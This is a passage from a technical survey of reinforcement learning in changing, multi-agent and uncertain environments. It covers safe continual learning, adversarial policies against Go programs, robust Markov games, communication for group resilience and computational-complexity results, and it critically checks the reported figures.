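| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that keeping to safety constraints is fundamentally in tension with retaining earlier skills. CPO, for example, kept safety costs low on the running robot but forgot more than any other method. On the arm, its costs also jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the button task returned, so the agent had apparently not retained how to follow that rule.

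The other results show a less direct conflict. On the running robot, Safe EWC had the lowest cost and almost the least forgetting, but it earned less reward, which is hard to avoid when the reward is for speed and the constraint limits speed. On the arm, Safe EWC also forgot little, but it succeeded only 14% of the time and so had little to forget. No method combined high success, little forgetting and low cost on the arm. Costs there also varied widely over the five runs, and PPO's standard deviation was more than twice its average.

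When the researchers moved Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the training loss, costs rose from 393 to 6,423, probably because the penalty no longer had any effect. The reward, forgetting and cost were identical to those of PPO with EWC, down to the last published digit. A recorded cost added to the loss is a constant, so it gives the network no gradient. The researchers suggest instead that the penalty was too weak in its new place.

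The study treats safety as a limit on average cost, which can hide violations that occur while the agent is adapting. An agent allowed one violation per 100 steps could break the rule on 100 consecutive steps after each change, commit no violations for the next 9,900, and still meet the limit. A coffee mug might survive that many consecutive violations, but they would destroy a rocket engine, which is one of the study's examples.

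### Slowing down before a change

If most violations come just after the environment changes, the agent could become more careful beforehand. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes restricting an agent's actions whenever the environment is about to change faster than the agent can safely adapt.

A network summarises recent transitions in a list of numbers, the *context*, and a second network forecasts the context a few steps ahead. The distance between the current and forecast contexts is the adaptation demand $A_t$. The agent's capacity $C$ comes from training runs. The designer collects the shifts after which violations soon fell to a tolerable level, and takes a chosen quantile of their sizes. The agent then allows only actions whose predicted risk is below

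$$\tau_t=\tau_0-\lambda\max\left(0,\;\frac{A_t}{C}-1\right)$$

where $\tau_0$ is the usual threshold and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent reacts. With $C=2$, $\tau_0=0.3$ and $\lambda=0.2$, a forecast shift of 3 lowers the threshold to 0.2. An action with a predicted risk of 0.25 is then no longer allowed, and a *shield* replaces it with the least risky permitted action. If there is none, the agent uses a cautious fallback. A second version of the method leaves the actions alone and lowers the reward for risky ones during training.

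Tomashevskiy tested both versions in a simulated motorway merge where the traffic kept switching between patterns. The table shows the percentage of steps with a collision, a near miss or too small a gap, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000–5,000 after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.9 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Lower reward for risk | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
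| Shield | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Both | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

Every version had fewer violations, but the table is weak evidence for the idea behind them. The traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so each 1,000-step stretch contained about 500 further switches. The first column therefore doesn't isolate recovery from a single change. Such frequent random switches also make the traffic pattern ten steps ahead nearly unpredictable.

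The comparison also lacks a shield with a fixed threshold, which would probably reduce violations by blocking risky actions even without a forecast. The paper doesn't report how well the cars did their task either, and a car that hardly moves may have few violations.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent with their definitions. The rate in the worst 1,000 steps can't be lower than the average rate over the 1,000 steps after each switch, but it is in the second and third rows.

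### When the forecast is wrong

If the agent in the example above wrongly forecast 1.9 instead of 3, the forecast would be within its capacity of 2, so under the formula the threshold wouldn't tighten at all. The ordinary threshold would still apply, but it would also protect less, because the agent estimates risk from its current context, which becomes outdated when the change arrives.

A forecast that is too high makes the agent needlessly cautious. If the threshold falls below the risk of every action, the agent uses its fallback at every step. On a motorway, braking for no reason is dangerous. The method also measures only the size of a change, so traffic that is about to thin out can trigger the same restrictions as traffic about to get worse.

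The estimate of capacity can be wrong even when the forecast is right. It counts only shifts from which the agent recovered. If the agent recovered from half of the shifts of size 3, those successes raise the estimate, but the failures don't lower it. The estimate also dates from training, so it will be too high if the network has since lost some of its ability to learn. Tomashevskiy's guarantee covers only a single step and requires the predicted risks to rank the actions correctly.

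Detecting changes after they happen doesn't require a forecast, but the agent is unprotected until it detects them. An agent could combine the two, tightening its threshold when either the forecast or a detector signals a change. This would limit how long a change the forecast missed does harm, but it would also cause more false alarms.

### What the benchmarks measure

Each of these studies built its own test, which makes the results hard to compare. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a common set of tools for such tests. It adds change to standard simulated environments, including grids, pole balancing and walking robots. One function, the scheduler, controls when a property such as gravity or friction changes, and another controls how. A user could, for example, make the pole heavier at every step and let gravity drift at random every third step.

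The user also decides whether the agent is told nothing about a change, only that one has happened, or also how large it is. A planner can also get a model of the current environment, but never of the future one. Of the 11 earlier studies that Keplinger and colleagues classify, six assume that an outside source tells the agent about a change, and two of those also assume that the agent knows the new conditions.

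In NS-Gym, the environment changes with the number of decisions the agent has made, so an agent that computes for a minute before each step faces the same environment as one that acts immediately. NS-Gym's standard output has a field for the reward but none for safety costs. The table compares the tests in this section on these points.

| Test | What the agent is told about a change | Does computing use up time? | Safety measured separately? |
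|---|---|---|---|
| PA-MCTS | The new conditions, sometimes with noise | No | No |
| ADA-MCTS | That a change has occurred | No | No |
| ProST | A noisy reading of what is changing | Yes | No |
| Safe continual learning | When each task begins | No | Yes |
| Adjustment speed | Nothing | No | Yes |

None of the five combines unannounced changes with time pressure and a separate measure of safety, although a rover or an ambulance service would face all of these at once. All five also took place in simulation. The radio-controlled car and the six-legged robot in earlier sections were real, but the researchers chose the change and could tolerate a few bad trials.

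## What happens when the environment contains other learning agents?

In most of the tests so far, the researchers decided how the environment would change, and the agent's behaviour did not affect those changes. But other learners respond to what the agent does, like the drivers who crowd onto a fast road. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a moving target, because each agent tries to learn the best response to the others, but that response changes as the others learn.

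### Why two learners can go round in circles

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. If player 2 mostly shows heads, player 1 should always show heads. But then player 2 should always show tails, so player 1 should switch to tails, and player 2 should go back to heads.

Learners that adjust gradually have the same problem. Let $x$ measure how strongly player 1 leans towards heads, from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and let $y$ be the same for player 2. Player 1's average reward per round is then $xy$, and player 2's is $-xy$. If both players update at the same time, each in the direction that raises its own reward, with a step size of $\eta$, then

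$$x\leftarrow x+\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-\eta x$$

The only resting point is $x=y=0$, where both players choose at random. But each update multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+\eta^2$, so the players spiral away from that point. With $\eta=0.1$, they complete a cycle about every 63 updates and end each one about 37% farther from the resting point. If player 1 starts by showing heads 60% of the time and player 2 half the time, one of them always shows the same side after about five cycles.

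Forgetting old results through windows or restarts helped when changes came from outside, but it doesn't stop the cycle. The guarantees for these methods depend on a variation budget. Here the players' own learning uses up that budget at a steady or rising rate, so the loss per round need not shrink over time.

### What counts as a solution?

The standard model for several agents is the *Markov game*. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a series of simultaneous games, one for each state. In a game with $n$ agents, each agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ from its own set of $A_i$ actions in each state $s$. The joint action $\mathbf{a}=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ determines each agent's reward $r_i(s,\mathbf{a})$ and the probability $P(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})$ that the next state is $s'$. The agents may share one reward, compete for a fixed total, or have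 interests that partly overlap.

No policy is best regardless of what the others do, so researchers look for an *equilibrium*, a combination of policies that no agent has a reason to leave. If $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ is agent $i$'s value under the joint policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies, then $\pi$ is a *Nash equilibrium* when

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)\ge V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}(s)\quad\text{for every agent } i\text{, every alternative policy }\pi_i'\text{ and every state } s$$

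In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose their actions independently. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* (CCE) also allows a shared signal, such as a traffic light, to coordinate them. Each agent must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it, and in a CCE no agent gains by ignoring it.

Suppose two drivers choose between road A, worth 10 to a driver who has it alone, and road B, worth 6 alone. If they pick the same road, each gets 2. If a coin toss decides who takes A and who takes B, each averages 8. A driver who ignores the coin while the other follows it averages 6 by always taking A or 4 by always taking B, so following the coin is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Without the coin, the only equilibrium that treats both drivers alike has each take A at random two-thirds of the time and average about 4.7.

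A CCE is also easier to reach by learning. If every agent in a single-state game has static regret of at most $R$ over $T$ rounds, no agent could have gained more than $R/T$ per round on average by always playing the same action. The distribution of their joint actions over those rounds is therefore close to a CCE when $R/T$ is small. In matching pennies, low-regret players may keep cycling, but each player's average choice approaches an even mix of heads and tails.

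### Four ways to respond

The simplest approach is to treat the other agents as part of the environment. This assumes that their policies are fixed, or at least change much more slowly than the agent learns. The approach takes little compute and sometimes works, but it fails in matching pennies because both players adapt at the same speed. Stored experience also becomes outdated as the other agents' policies change, even if the physical environment stays the same.

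A second approach is to train the agents together and let them act separately. During training, a network called a *critic* takes every agent's observations and actions as input and estimates how good the actions are. Given all the actions, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on how the agents' policies change, which removes one reason the learning problem keeps shifting. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, without the critic. The designer must control every agent during training, so the method suits a fleet of warehouse robots better than a car among human drivers. It offers no protection against partners or opponents that were absent from training.

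Alternatively, an agent can model the others and predict what they will do. If player 2 in matching pennies shows heads 70% of the time, a player 1 that notices can always show heads and win 0.4 per round on average. Prediction can also stop the spiral. Suppose each player responds to where the other's lean will be after its next ordinary update, not to where it is now. The updates become

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,(y-\eta x),\qquad y\leftarrow y-\eta\,(x+\eta y)$$

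With $\eta=0.1$, the players now move about 27% closer to the resting point in each cycle. If only one player looks ahead, they keep circling without moving steadily inwards or outwards.

These calculations assume that the players know each other's learning rule. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish agents that choose from a fixed list of opponent types, agents that learn a model of the opponent from scratch, and agents with a *theory of mind*, which assume that the opponent is also reasoning about them. Each can fail if the opponent doesn't fit its assumptions. If player 1 always shows heads to exploit a 70% habit, an opponent who predicts this wins every round. Random play would have protected player 1 but given up the gain of 0.4 per round. An earlier section covered learning to secure such a guaranteed value.

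The fourth approach is to train the agent with a varied population of partners or opponents, so that it can't rely on the habits of any one of them. This assumes whoever the agent meets later resembles someone in the population. It needs much more computation than training against a single opponent, and adding members doesn't help if they all have the same weakness.

### Beating programs that beat everyone else

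Go programs provide the best-known example of a shared weakness. Superhuman programs such as KataGo learn mainly by playing against copies of themselves, which is called *self-play*. If the program misjudges a type of position, its opponent usually does too, so neither learns to exploit the mistake.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The program chose its moves by searching ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won mainly by leading KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured while KataGo failed to detect the danger, rather than by playing Go well in general. The strategy also worked against other Go programs, and human experts could use it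 without a computer's help.

An opponent can also win just by behaving strangely. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against simulated robots. One was meant to block a runner, but it won by collapsing and moving its limbs in ways that made the runner fall over.

The obvious defence is to train on the attacks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against new attackers trained to beat them.

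| Defence | Share of games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood the new ones, most of which were variants of the same ring trick. The attackers could train for a long time against a program that never changed, which few real opponents can do. Still, the results show that playing very well on average gives little protection against an opponent searching for a weakness.

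### New partners in cooperative games

Agents can perform poorly with unfamiliar partners even when they share a goal. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players can't see their own cards and give each other limited hints. Agents trained by self-play develop private conventions about what a hint means. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu and colleagues report that agents trained with one strong method scored about 24 out of 25 points with their training partners, but only about 2.5 with agents from separate runs of the same training.

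The researchers addressed this by randomly relabelling interchangeable things, such as card colours, for each partner during training. A convention like "red means play your first card" then stops working, so the agents have to use hints that make sense to a stranger. This raised the score with unfamiliar partners from about 2.5 to about 15, and to about 22 when the researchers added another training task. But the designer has to know which things are interchangeable.

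The same problem occurs with human partners in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained by self-play did much worse with people than with copies of themselves, and that training with a model of human play helped. Strouse and colleagues (2021) avoided the need for human data. They trained several self-play agents from different random starts, kept copies from early and late in training, and trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. The early copies gave the new agent practice with less skilled partners. It did better with new partners, including people, than agents trained by self-play did.

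### When the physical environment is ambiguous as well

A team trained in a simulator may also face different physics in the real world. A *robust Markov game* gives each agent $i$ an ambiguity set of transition probabilities, with radius $\sigma_i$, around a nominal model, usually the simulator. Each agent maximises its worst-case return over this set, given the other agents' policies. In a robust Nash equilibrium or robust CCE, no agent can raise its worst-case return by deviating.

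Agents can plan for different worst cases at the same time. If one driver depends on a bridge and another on a tunnel, the first plans for a slow bridge and the second for a slow tunnel, even if they can't both be slow at once.

Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning*, define a broader version of the game in which observations, actions and rewards can also be wrong. They didn't prove that this general game always has a robust Nash equilibrium. Their training method starts without noise and raises the level each time the agents succeed, skipping levels the agents can already handle. They report better robustness than earlier methods in three small games with two kinds of noise at once. The equilibrium they define assumes the worst case, but the noise in their model comes from a bell-shaped distribution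 cut off at two standard deviations.

### Why data needs can grow exponentially

If agent $i$ has $A_i$ actions, then $n$ agents have $A_1\times A_2\times\dots\times A_n$ joint actions in each state. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have almost 10 million. Earlier methods for robust Markov games put a separate ambiguity set around the transition probabilities for each joint action, so they needed data on all of them.

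Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by changing the ambiguity set. They first average the nominal probabilities over what the other agents are likely to do,

$$\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\pi(\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s,a_i)\,P^0(s'\mid s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

where $P^0$ is the nominal model and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ the other agents' actions. They then put a single set of radius $\sigma_i$ around this average for each state and each of the agent's own actions. The agent can estimate the average by trying its own action while the others act as usual, without listing every combination. Ten agents with five actions each have only 50 actions of their own in total.

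The new set also changes what the agent guards against. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 if the other driver gives way, which happens 70% of the time, and a state worth 0 otherwise. The adversary can move 0.2 of the probability. With the old approach, which uses a separate set for each joint action, it can lower the value from 10 to 8 when the other driver gives way but can't lower the 0 when the driver doesn't, so the worst-case average is $0.7\times8=5.6$. With the new set, which is built around the average, the adversary can lower the chance of the good state from 0.7 to 0.5, so the worst case is 5. In effect, it can also make the other driver less likely to give way. At the same radius, the new set always allows at least as much harm as the old approach. Shi and colleagues argue that the new set also fits how people in economic experiments deal with uncertainty about other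 players.

The second change is to look for a robust CCE instead of a robust Nash equilibrium. Shi and colleagues prove that a robust Nash equilibrium always exists with their ambiguity set, but even without ambiguity, learning one can take an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of agents. (Computing one can be hard too, as the next section explains.)

Their published formula for a robust CCE appears to be stricter than this. Read literally, it lets an agent choose its deviation after the others' policies have been drawn, so every draw would have to be a robust Nash equilibrium. They presumably intend the weaker condition described in the accompanying text, in which the agent knows only how likely each draw is.

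### How the agents learn it

Shi and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode, running many rounds of learning at each step. In each round, every agent tries each of its actions in each state several times while the other agents follow their current policies. The algorithm then estimates the worst-case value of each action and shifts each agent's policy towards the actions that have done best so far. It does this with a method designed for adversarial rewards, which suits this problem because the other agents' policies keep changing during learning.

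Unlike in an ordinary Markov game, the agent needs more than one sample per action here. In the two-driver example, a single sample shows either the good state or the bad one. The worst-case estimate is then 8 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages 5.6, while the true value is 5. Averaging more of these estimates would not remove the error, so the agent has to combine several samples before it calculates the worst case.

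With $S$ states, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, the algorithm finds a robust CCE in which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples it needs is at most of the order of

$$\frac{S\,H^{6}\sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^{4}}\,\min\Bigl\{H,\frac{1}{\min_i\sigma_i}\Bigr\}$$

The best earlier bound has $H^3$ and $\varepsilon^2$ instead of $H^6$ and $\varepsilon^4$, but it uses the product of the agents' action counts rather than their sum. The table compares the two bounds for 100 states, five actions per agent, ten steps, $\sigma_i=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=1$, which is a tenth of the highest possible return.

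| Agents | Samples, separate set for each joint action | Samples, one set around the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 million | 5 billion |
| 5 | 1.6 billion | 13 billion |
| 10 | 4.9 trillion | 25 billion |
| 20 | $4.8\times10^{19}$ | 50 billion |

The new method needs less data than the other method when there are seven or more agents. If the agents have to be ten times as accurate, it needs less only when there are ten or more, because its data needs grow faster as the required accuracy rises. The two bounds also apply to different ambiguity sets, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

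The guarantee requires a game with finitely many states and actions, and an ambiguity set defined by total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved. The agents must also have a simulator of the nominal environment in which they can try any joint action from any state.

### Larger state spaces

Billions of samples is already a lot for 100 states, and many real problems have too many states to list. In *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, Gai and Shi (2026) keep the averaged ambiguity set and the robust CCE but describe the state and each agent's own action by $d$ known features. They assume that, whatever policies the other agents follow, the agent's average reward and nominal transition probabilities depend linearly on these features. The other environments in the ambiguity set don't have to be linear.

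With a simulator, their algorithm needs at most on the order of $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. It needs data only on a well-chosen set of states and actions, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of states. With 20 features, ten steps and $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is about 8 trillion samples. For a small problem with a separate feature for every state and action, it is far larger than that of Shi and colleagues, so the method makes sense only when a few features describe very many states.

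Gai and Shi also give a method that learns while acting, with a regret over $T$ episodes of at most the order of

$$d\,\max_i A_i\,H^2\sqrt{T}$$

With 20 features, five actions and ten steps, this becomes informative after about a million episodes. However, the agents have to collect their data in environments close to the worst case rather than the nominal one. The algorithm uses deliberately pessimistic value estimates to work out what those environments are. A designer could create them in a simulator, but could rarely do so in the real world.

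Neither paper covers an environment that keeps changing while the agents learn, and neither guarantees good results with an unfamiliar partner who doesn't follow the equilibrium.

### Does communication help a group recover?

A group may have one advantage over a single agent after a change. If one taxi finds a blocked road, it can warn the others. Shraga, Azran and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL*, tested whether groups that communicate recover better. They measure *group resilience* as the average reward after a disturbance divided by the reward before it,

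$$C_K=\frac{\text{average of }U(M')}{U(M)}$$

where $M$ is the original environment, $U$ is the group's total reward, and $M'$ is drawn at random from environments within a distance $K$ of the original. The distance adds up the differences in rewards and transition probabilities over all states.

The experiments used three simulated environments. In Cleanup, seven agents harvest apples, which grow only if someone cleans a river. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many in one place. In the third, two or three taxis carry passengers around a grid. Disturbances included adding walls, changing starting positions, moving the river, and removing or relocating apples and passengers. The agents kept learning afterwards, so the score depends on how quickly they relearned as well as on how much their old behaviour still helped.

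Most of the communication methods use *surprise*, the gap between the reward an agent expected and the reward it got. With mandatory broadcasting, each agent sends its most surprising experiences to the others, which learn from those experiences as if they were their own. In the two "emergent" methods, agents send symbols with no fixed meaning and learn to choose those that would have reduced their own surprise (self-centred) or the whole group's (group-centred). With social influence, an existing method, agents send the messages that most affect what the others do next. The table shows the share of reward that groups kept.

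| Communication | Cleanup, K = 50 | Cleanup, K = 200 | Harvest, K = 200 | Taxis, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 6% | 25% | 27% |
| Social influence | 78% | 25% | 36% | 38% |
| Mandatory broadcasting | 69% | 21% | 38% | 35% |
| Emergent, self-centred | 64% | 15% | 33% | 38% |
| Emergent, group-centred | 77% | 27% | 36% | 34% |

Communication helped most in Cleanup after a large disturbance. Before the change, the group-centred agents there already earned about three times as much as the silent ones, so their reward afterwards was roughly 14 times as high. The other gains are less certain because each figure is an average of only eight runs that varied a lot. For the taxis at K = 200, the difference between 27% and 38% is smaller than the typical spread between runs of the same method.

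Shraga and colleagues state that every communication method beat silence, which is true except for the taxis at K = 50, where the self-centred method and silence tied at 67%. They also give the gain in Cleanup at K = 200 as 180%, which matches none of their figures. The gains in the table range from 150% for the self-centred method to 350% for the group-centred one.

The figures also predate the 2025 journal version, since the same table appears in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI* (Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2022). The two versions name different learning algorithms for the taxis but report identical results. The 2025 version adds a mining game in which two agents must work together to extract gold. There too, agents that shared surprising experiences recovered better than agents that didn't.

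It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from collaboration itself, because agents that receive others' experiences have more data to learn from, and a single agent with more data would also relearn faster. The tests also assume honest and reliable messages. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that a group can score well while performing poorly, since agents that earn almost nothing before a change have little to lose.

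### How well do trained teams cope with disturbances?

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of trained teams in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams for 18 tasks in four simulators based on real robots or real data. The tasks covered robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and the voltage of a power grid. They varied 15 training choices, one at a time, and trained each version five times, which produced 3,060 trained teams. They tested each team in 27 ways.

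The team's policies stayed fixed during the tests. Li and colleagues call a team *robust* if it does well during a disturbance, and *resilient* if it does well after the disturbance ends, starting from the state the disturbance left it in. A traffic system might keep cars moving despite faulty sensors but be unable to clear a jam, or the reverse.

The disturbances changed what the agents observed, what they did, or physical properties such as mass. Disturbances to observations and actions ranged from random noise to attacks by a trained adversary, and affected either all agents slightly or one agent severely.

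Under mild disturbances, the teams that cooperated best in normal conditions also tended to be the most robust and resilient. This link weakened as disturbances grew more severe, so a high score in training poorly predicts how a team will handle a serious fault. Robustness to one kind of disturbance also did not reliably predict robustness to another. A team that coped with noisy actions could fail with noisy observations, and one that coped with slight noise in every agent could fail when a single agent was badly affected.

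The training method influenced which disturbances a team could handle. MADDPG, which adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training, coped better with disturbed actions. MAPPO and HAPPO, two multi-agent relatives of PPO, coped better with disturbed observations. More exploration helped MAPPO and HAPPO in all respects, which fits the earlier results on the entropy bonus. Sharing one set of network weights among all agents, a common way to reduce the data needed for training, made teams worse on average. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared policy adapts to partners that behave like itself, and so copes badly when one malfunctions. Sharing still helped when all the agents were of the same kind.

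Choosing the best training settings for each task raised performance by an average of 53% in normal conditions, 35% during disturbances and 60% after them. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same scores they reported. Their advice to stop training early has the same problem. They kept the version of each team with the best combined score, which can't be lower than the final version's score.

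Applying the chosen settings without retuning to ERNIE, a method designed for robustness, raised its performance during disturbances by 66% on average, so even this method depended heavily on ordinary training settings.

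## Which of these problems are too hard to compute?

An agent can fail because it has too little data or because it can't process the data it has. In the combination lock that Tian and colleagues studied, the agent learns nothing until it guesses a whole code, so a faster computer wouldn't help. Other problems stay hard even when the agent knows every probability and only has to work out what to do, so more data wouldn't help.

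Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Ordinary MDPs are tractable, but their size here means the total number of states and actions. An environment with 50 on/off features has about $10^{15}$ states, so a tractable problem can still be far too large to solve in practice.

Researchers can rarely prove outright that a problem is intractable. They usually show that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, such as drawing up a timetable. It is *PSPACE-hard* if the same is true for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. It is *PPAD-hard* if the same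 is true for every problem that must have a solution because one lies at the end of a path with a known start, though the path may be too long to follow.

One way to check whether *n* yes/no variables can satisfy a list of conditions is to try all $2^n$ combinations. The *strong exponential time hypothesis* (SETH) is the conjecture that no method is substantially faster once each condition may involve enough variables. By assuming SETH, researchers can also show that some tractable problems cannot be solved much faster than with known methods.

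### Updating a plan after a small change

*The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) examines how long an agent needs to update its plan after a small change in its environment. The agent knows exactly what changed, so it doesn't have to detect or learn anything. Each change affects one action in one state at one step of the episode, and moves probability from one possible next state to another. After every change, the agent must estimate the best achievable return from the start of the episode.

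They proved that if SETH holds, the average time per change must be close to $S\times A\times H$ in the worst case, for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. Under the same assumption, even a rough estimate takes about as long. With a reward of at most 1 per step, no substantially faster method can distinguish a series of changes in which the best return reaches $H/4$ at some point from one in which it never exceeds $H/100$.

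The proof starts from a problem about two collections, B and C, of $n$ sets each, whose elements come from a small pool. Either some set in C lies inside a set in B, or no set in C shares more than a tiny fraction of its elements with any set in B. Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams (2017) showed that under SETH, deciding which case holds takes about as long as comparing all $n^2$ pairs.

Papadimitriou and Peng turn this puzzle into an MDP. The agent picks a B set and lands on one of its elements at random. If that element belongs to the current C set, the agent earns 1 per step for the second half of the episode. Otherwise it earns nothing. The best achievable return therefore shows how much the best B set overlaps with the current C set.

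Moving to the next C set only requires changing where the elements lead. The pool is small, so this takes few changes, and going through all the C sets takes little more than *n* changes. The answers solve a problem that needs about $n^2$ time, so each change must take about *n* time on average. The construction fits nearly $SAH$ of the B sets into the MDP at once, which gives the result.

However, a C set may be much smaller than the B set around it. If the B set has ten times as many elements, the agent succeeds on only 10% of tries. The full construction gives it ten tries, which raises its chance of success to 65% and its return to about $0.33H$. If the C set is 100 times smaller still, the agent's chance of succeeding within ten tries is about 1%, and its return is about $0.005H$.

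Recalculating from scratch, backwards from the last step, also takes about $SAH$ time when each action has few possible next states, as in the proof. So in the worst case, a clever update saves almost no time. Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting may be better than updating. They suggest exploring further after each change and restarting once the benefits of exploring diminish. An agent that recalculates only once every 1,000 changes takes about a thousandth as much time per change, but it acts on an outdated plan in between.

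However, the theorem covers only computing time. An algorithm such as RestartQ-UCB doesn't know the new probabilities when it restarts, so it also has to explore again, which reduces the reward it collects.

### Why adding an action is easier

When the designer adds a new action and changes nothing else, the best achievable values cannot fall, because the agent can always ignore the new action. Papadimitriou and Peng use this in an algorithm that passes on a rise in a state's value to earlier states only once the rise reaches $\varepsilon/4H$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. No value can exceed $H$, so each state passes on at most $4H^2/\varepsilon$ rises, however many actions the designer adds.

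The algorithm also estimates where each action leads from a sample of about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ next states, so only those states can affect the estimate. Multiplying the two figures gives a computing time of order $H^5/\varepsilon^3$ per new action, ignoring logarithms. For ten steps and an allowed error of 1, that is about 100,000 operations, regardless of the number of states.

This argument fails if existing transitions can change. When a bridge keeps closing and reopening, values can fall and rise any number of times, and each swing may affect every state from which the agent can reach the bridge. Even if the only changes are new actions, the time per action grows almost in proportion to the number of actions added, $T$, when the allowed error must shrink in proportion to $1/T$. This again assumes SETH.

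### When the worst case doesn't split up by state

Robust MDPs are tractable when the ambiguity set is rectangular and has a reasonably simple shape, but links between states can make them NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and colleagues that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a round trip along one-way roads can visit every town exactly once.

In the corresponding robust MDP, the agent has no choice of action and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in its home town. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road and tries to keep the agent away from home. The ambiguity set also requires the probabilities of all the roads into each town to add up to one, so the adversary can't choose them separately for each town. If it could, it would only have to solve an ordinary MDP.

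This condition makes the agent spend equal time in all the towns it keeps visiting. With *n* towns, it gets home at least once every *n* steps on average. Because of discounting, the adversary does best if every trip home takes exactly *n* steps, which is possible only if there is a round trip that visits each town once. The worst-case discounted reward is then $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, or about 2.44 for five towns and $\gamma=0.9$. Without such a round trip, it is higher. So even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard.

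### A class that looked tractable

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, looked for ambiguity sets that link states but stay tractable. In their model, every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few shared distributions, called *factors*, which the adversary can choose independently of one another. They gave an efficient algorithm for finding the best worst-case policy, assuming that rewards depend only on the current state and action.

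Grand-Clément proves that without this assumption, evaluating a single policy is NP-hard even with one factor. He credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding the proof, which uses the problem of finding the largest group of people who all know one another.

At each step, the agent meets a person drawn from a distribution that the adversary chose at the start. It earns 1 if it meets the same person twice in a row, or two people in a row who don't know each other. The adversary's best choice is to spread the probability equally over the largest group of mutual acquaintances. If that group has *k* people, the agent earns a reward only when it meets the same person twice in a row, which has probability $1/k$. Motzkin and Straus proved that no other distribution does better for the adversary. Computing the worst-case return therefore gives the size of the largest group, which is NP-hard to find.

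The problem is hard because the reward depends on two draws in a row, so the adversary's probabilities are multiplied together. If the reward depended only on the current person, the adversary would put all the probability on the least rewarding person.

In an ordinary MDP, it is harmless to assume that rewards don't depend on the next state, because one can replace a reward that does with its average. In a robust MDP, that average changes with the adversary's choice. The new proof is consistent with the earlier papers, which made this assumption, but their results don't extend to general rewards.

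Even with the assumption, shared factors offer less advantage over rectangular sets than they seem to. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that under this assumption, every policy that depends only on the current state has the same worst-case return over the original set as over the smallest rectangular set containing it. Goyal and Grand-Clement had reported better worst-case results with shared factors than with a rectangular set in two numerical examples. That advantage must have come from the particular sets they compared, because a suitable rectangular set would have led to the same policy.

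### Links that stay tractable

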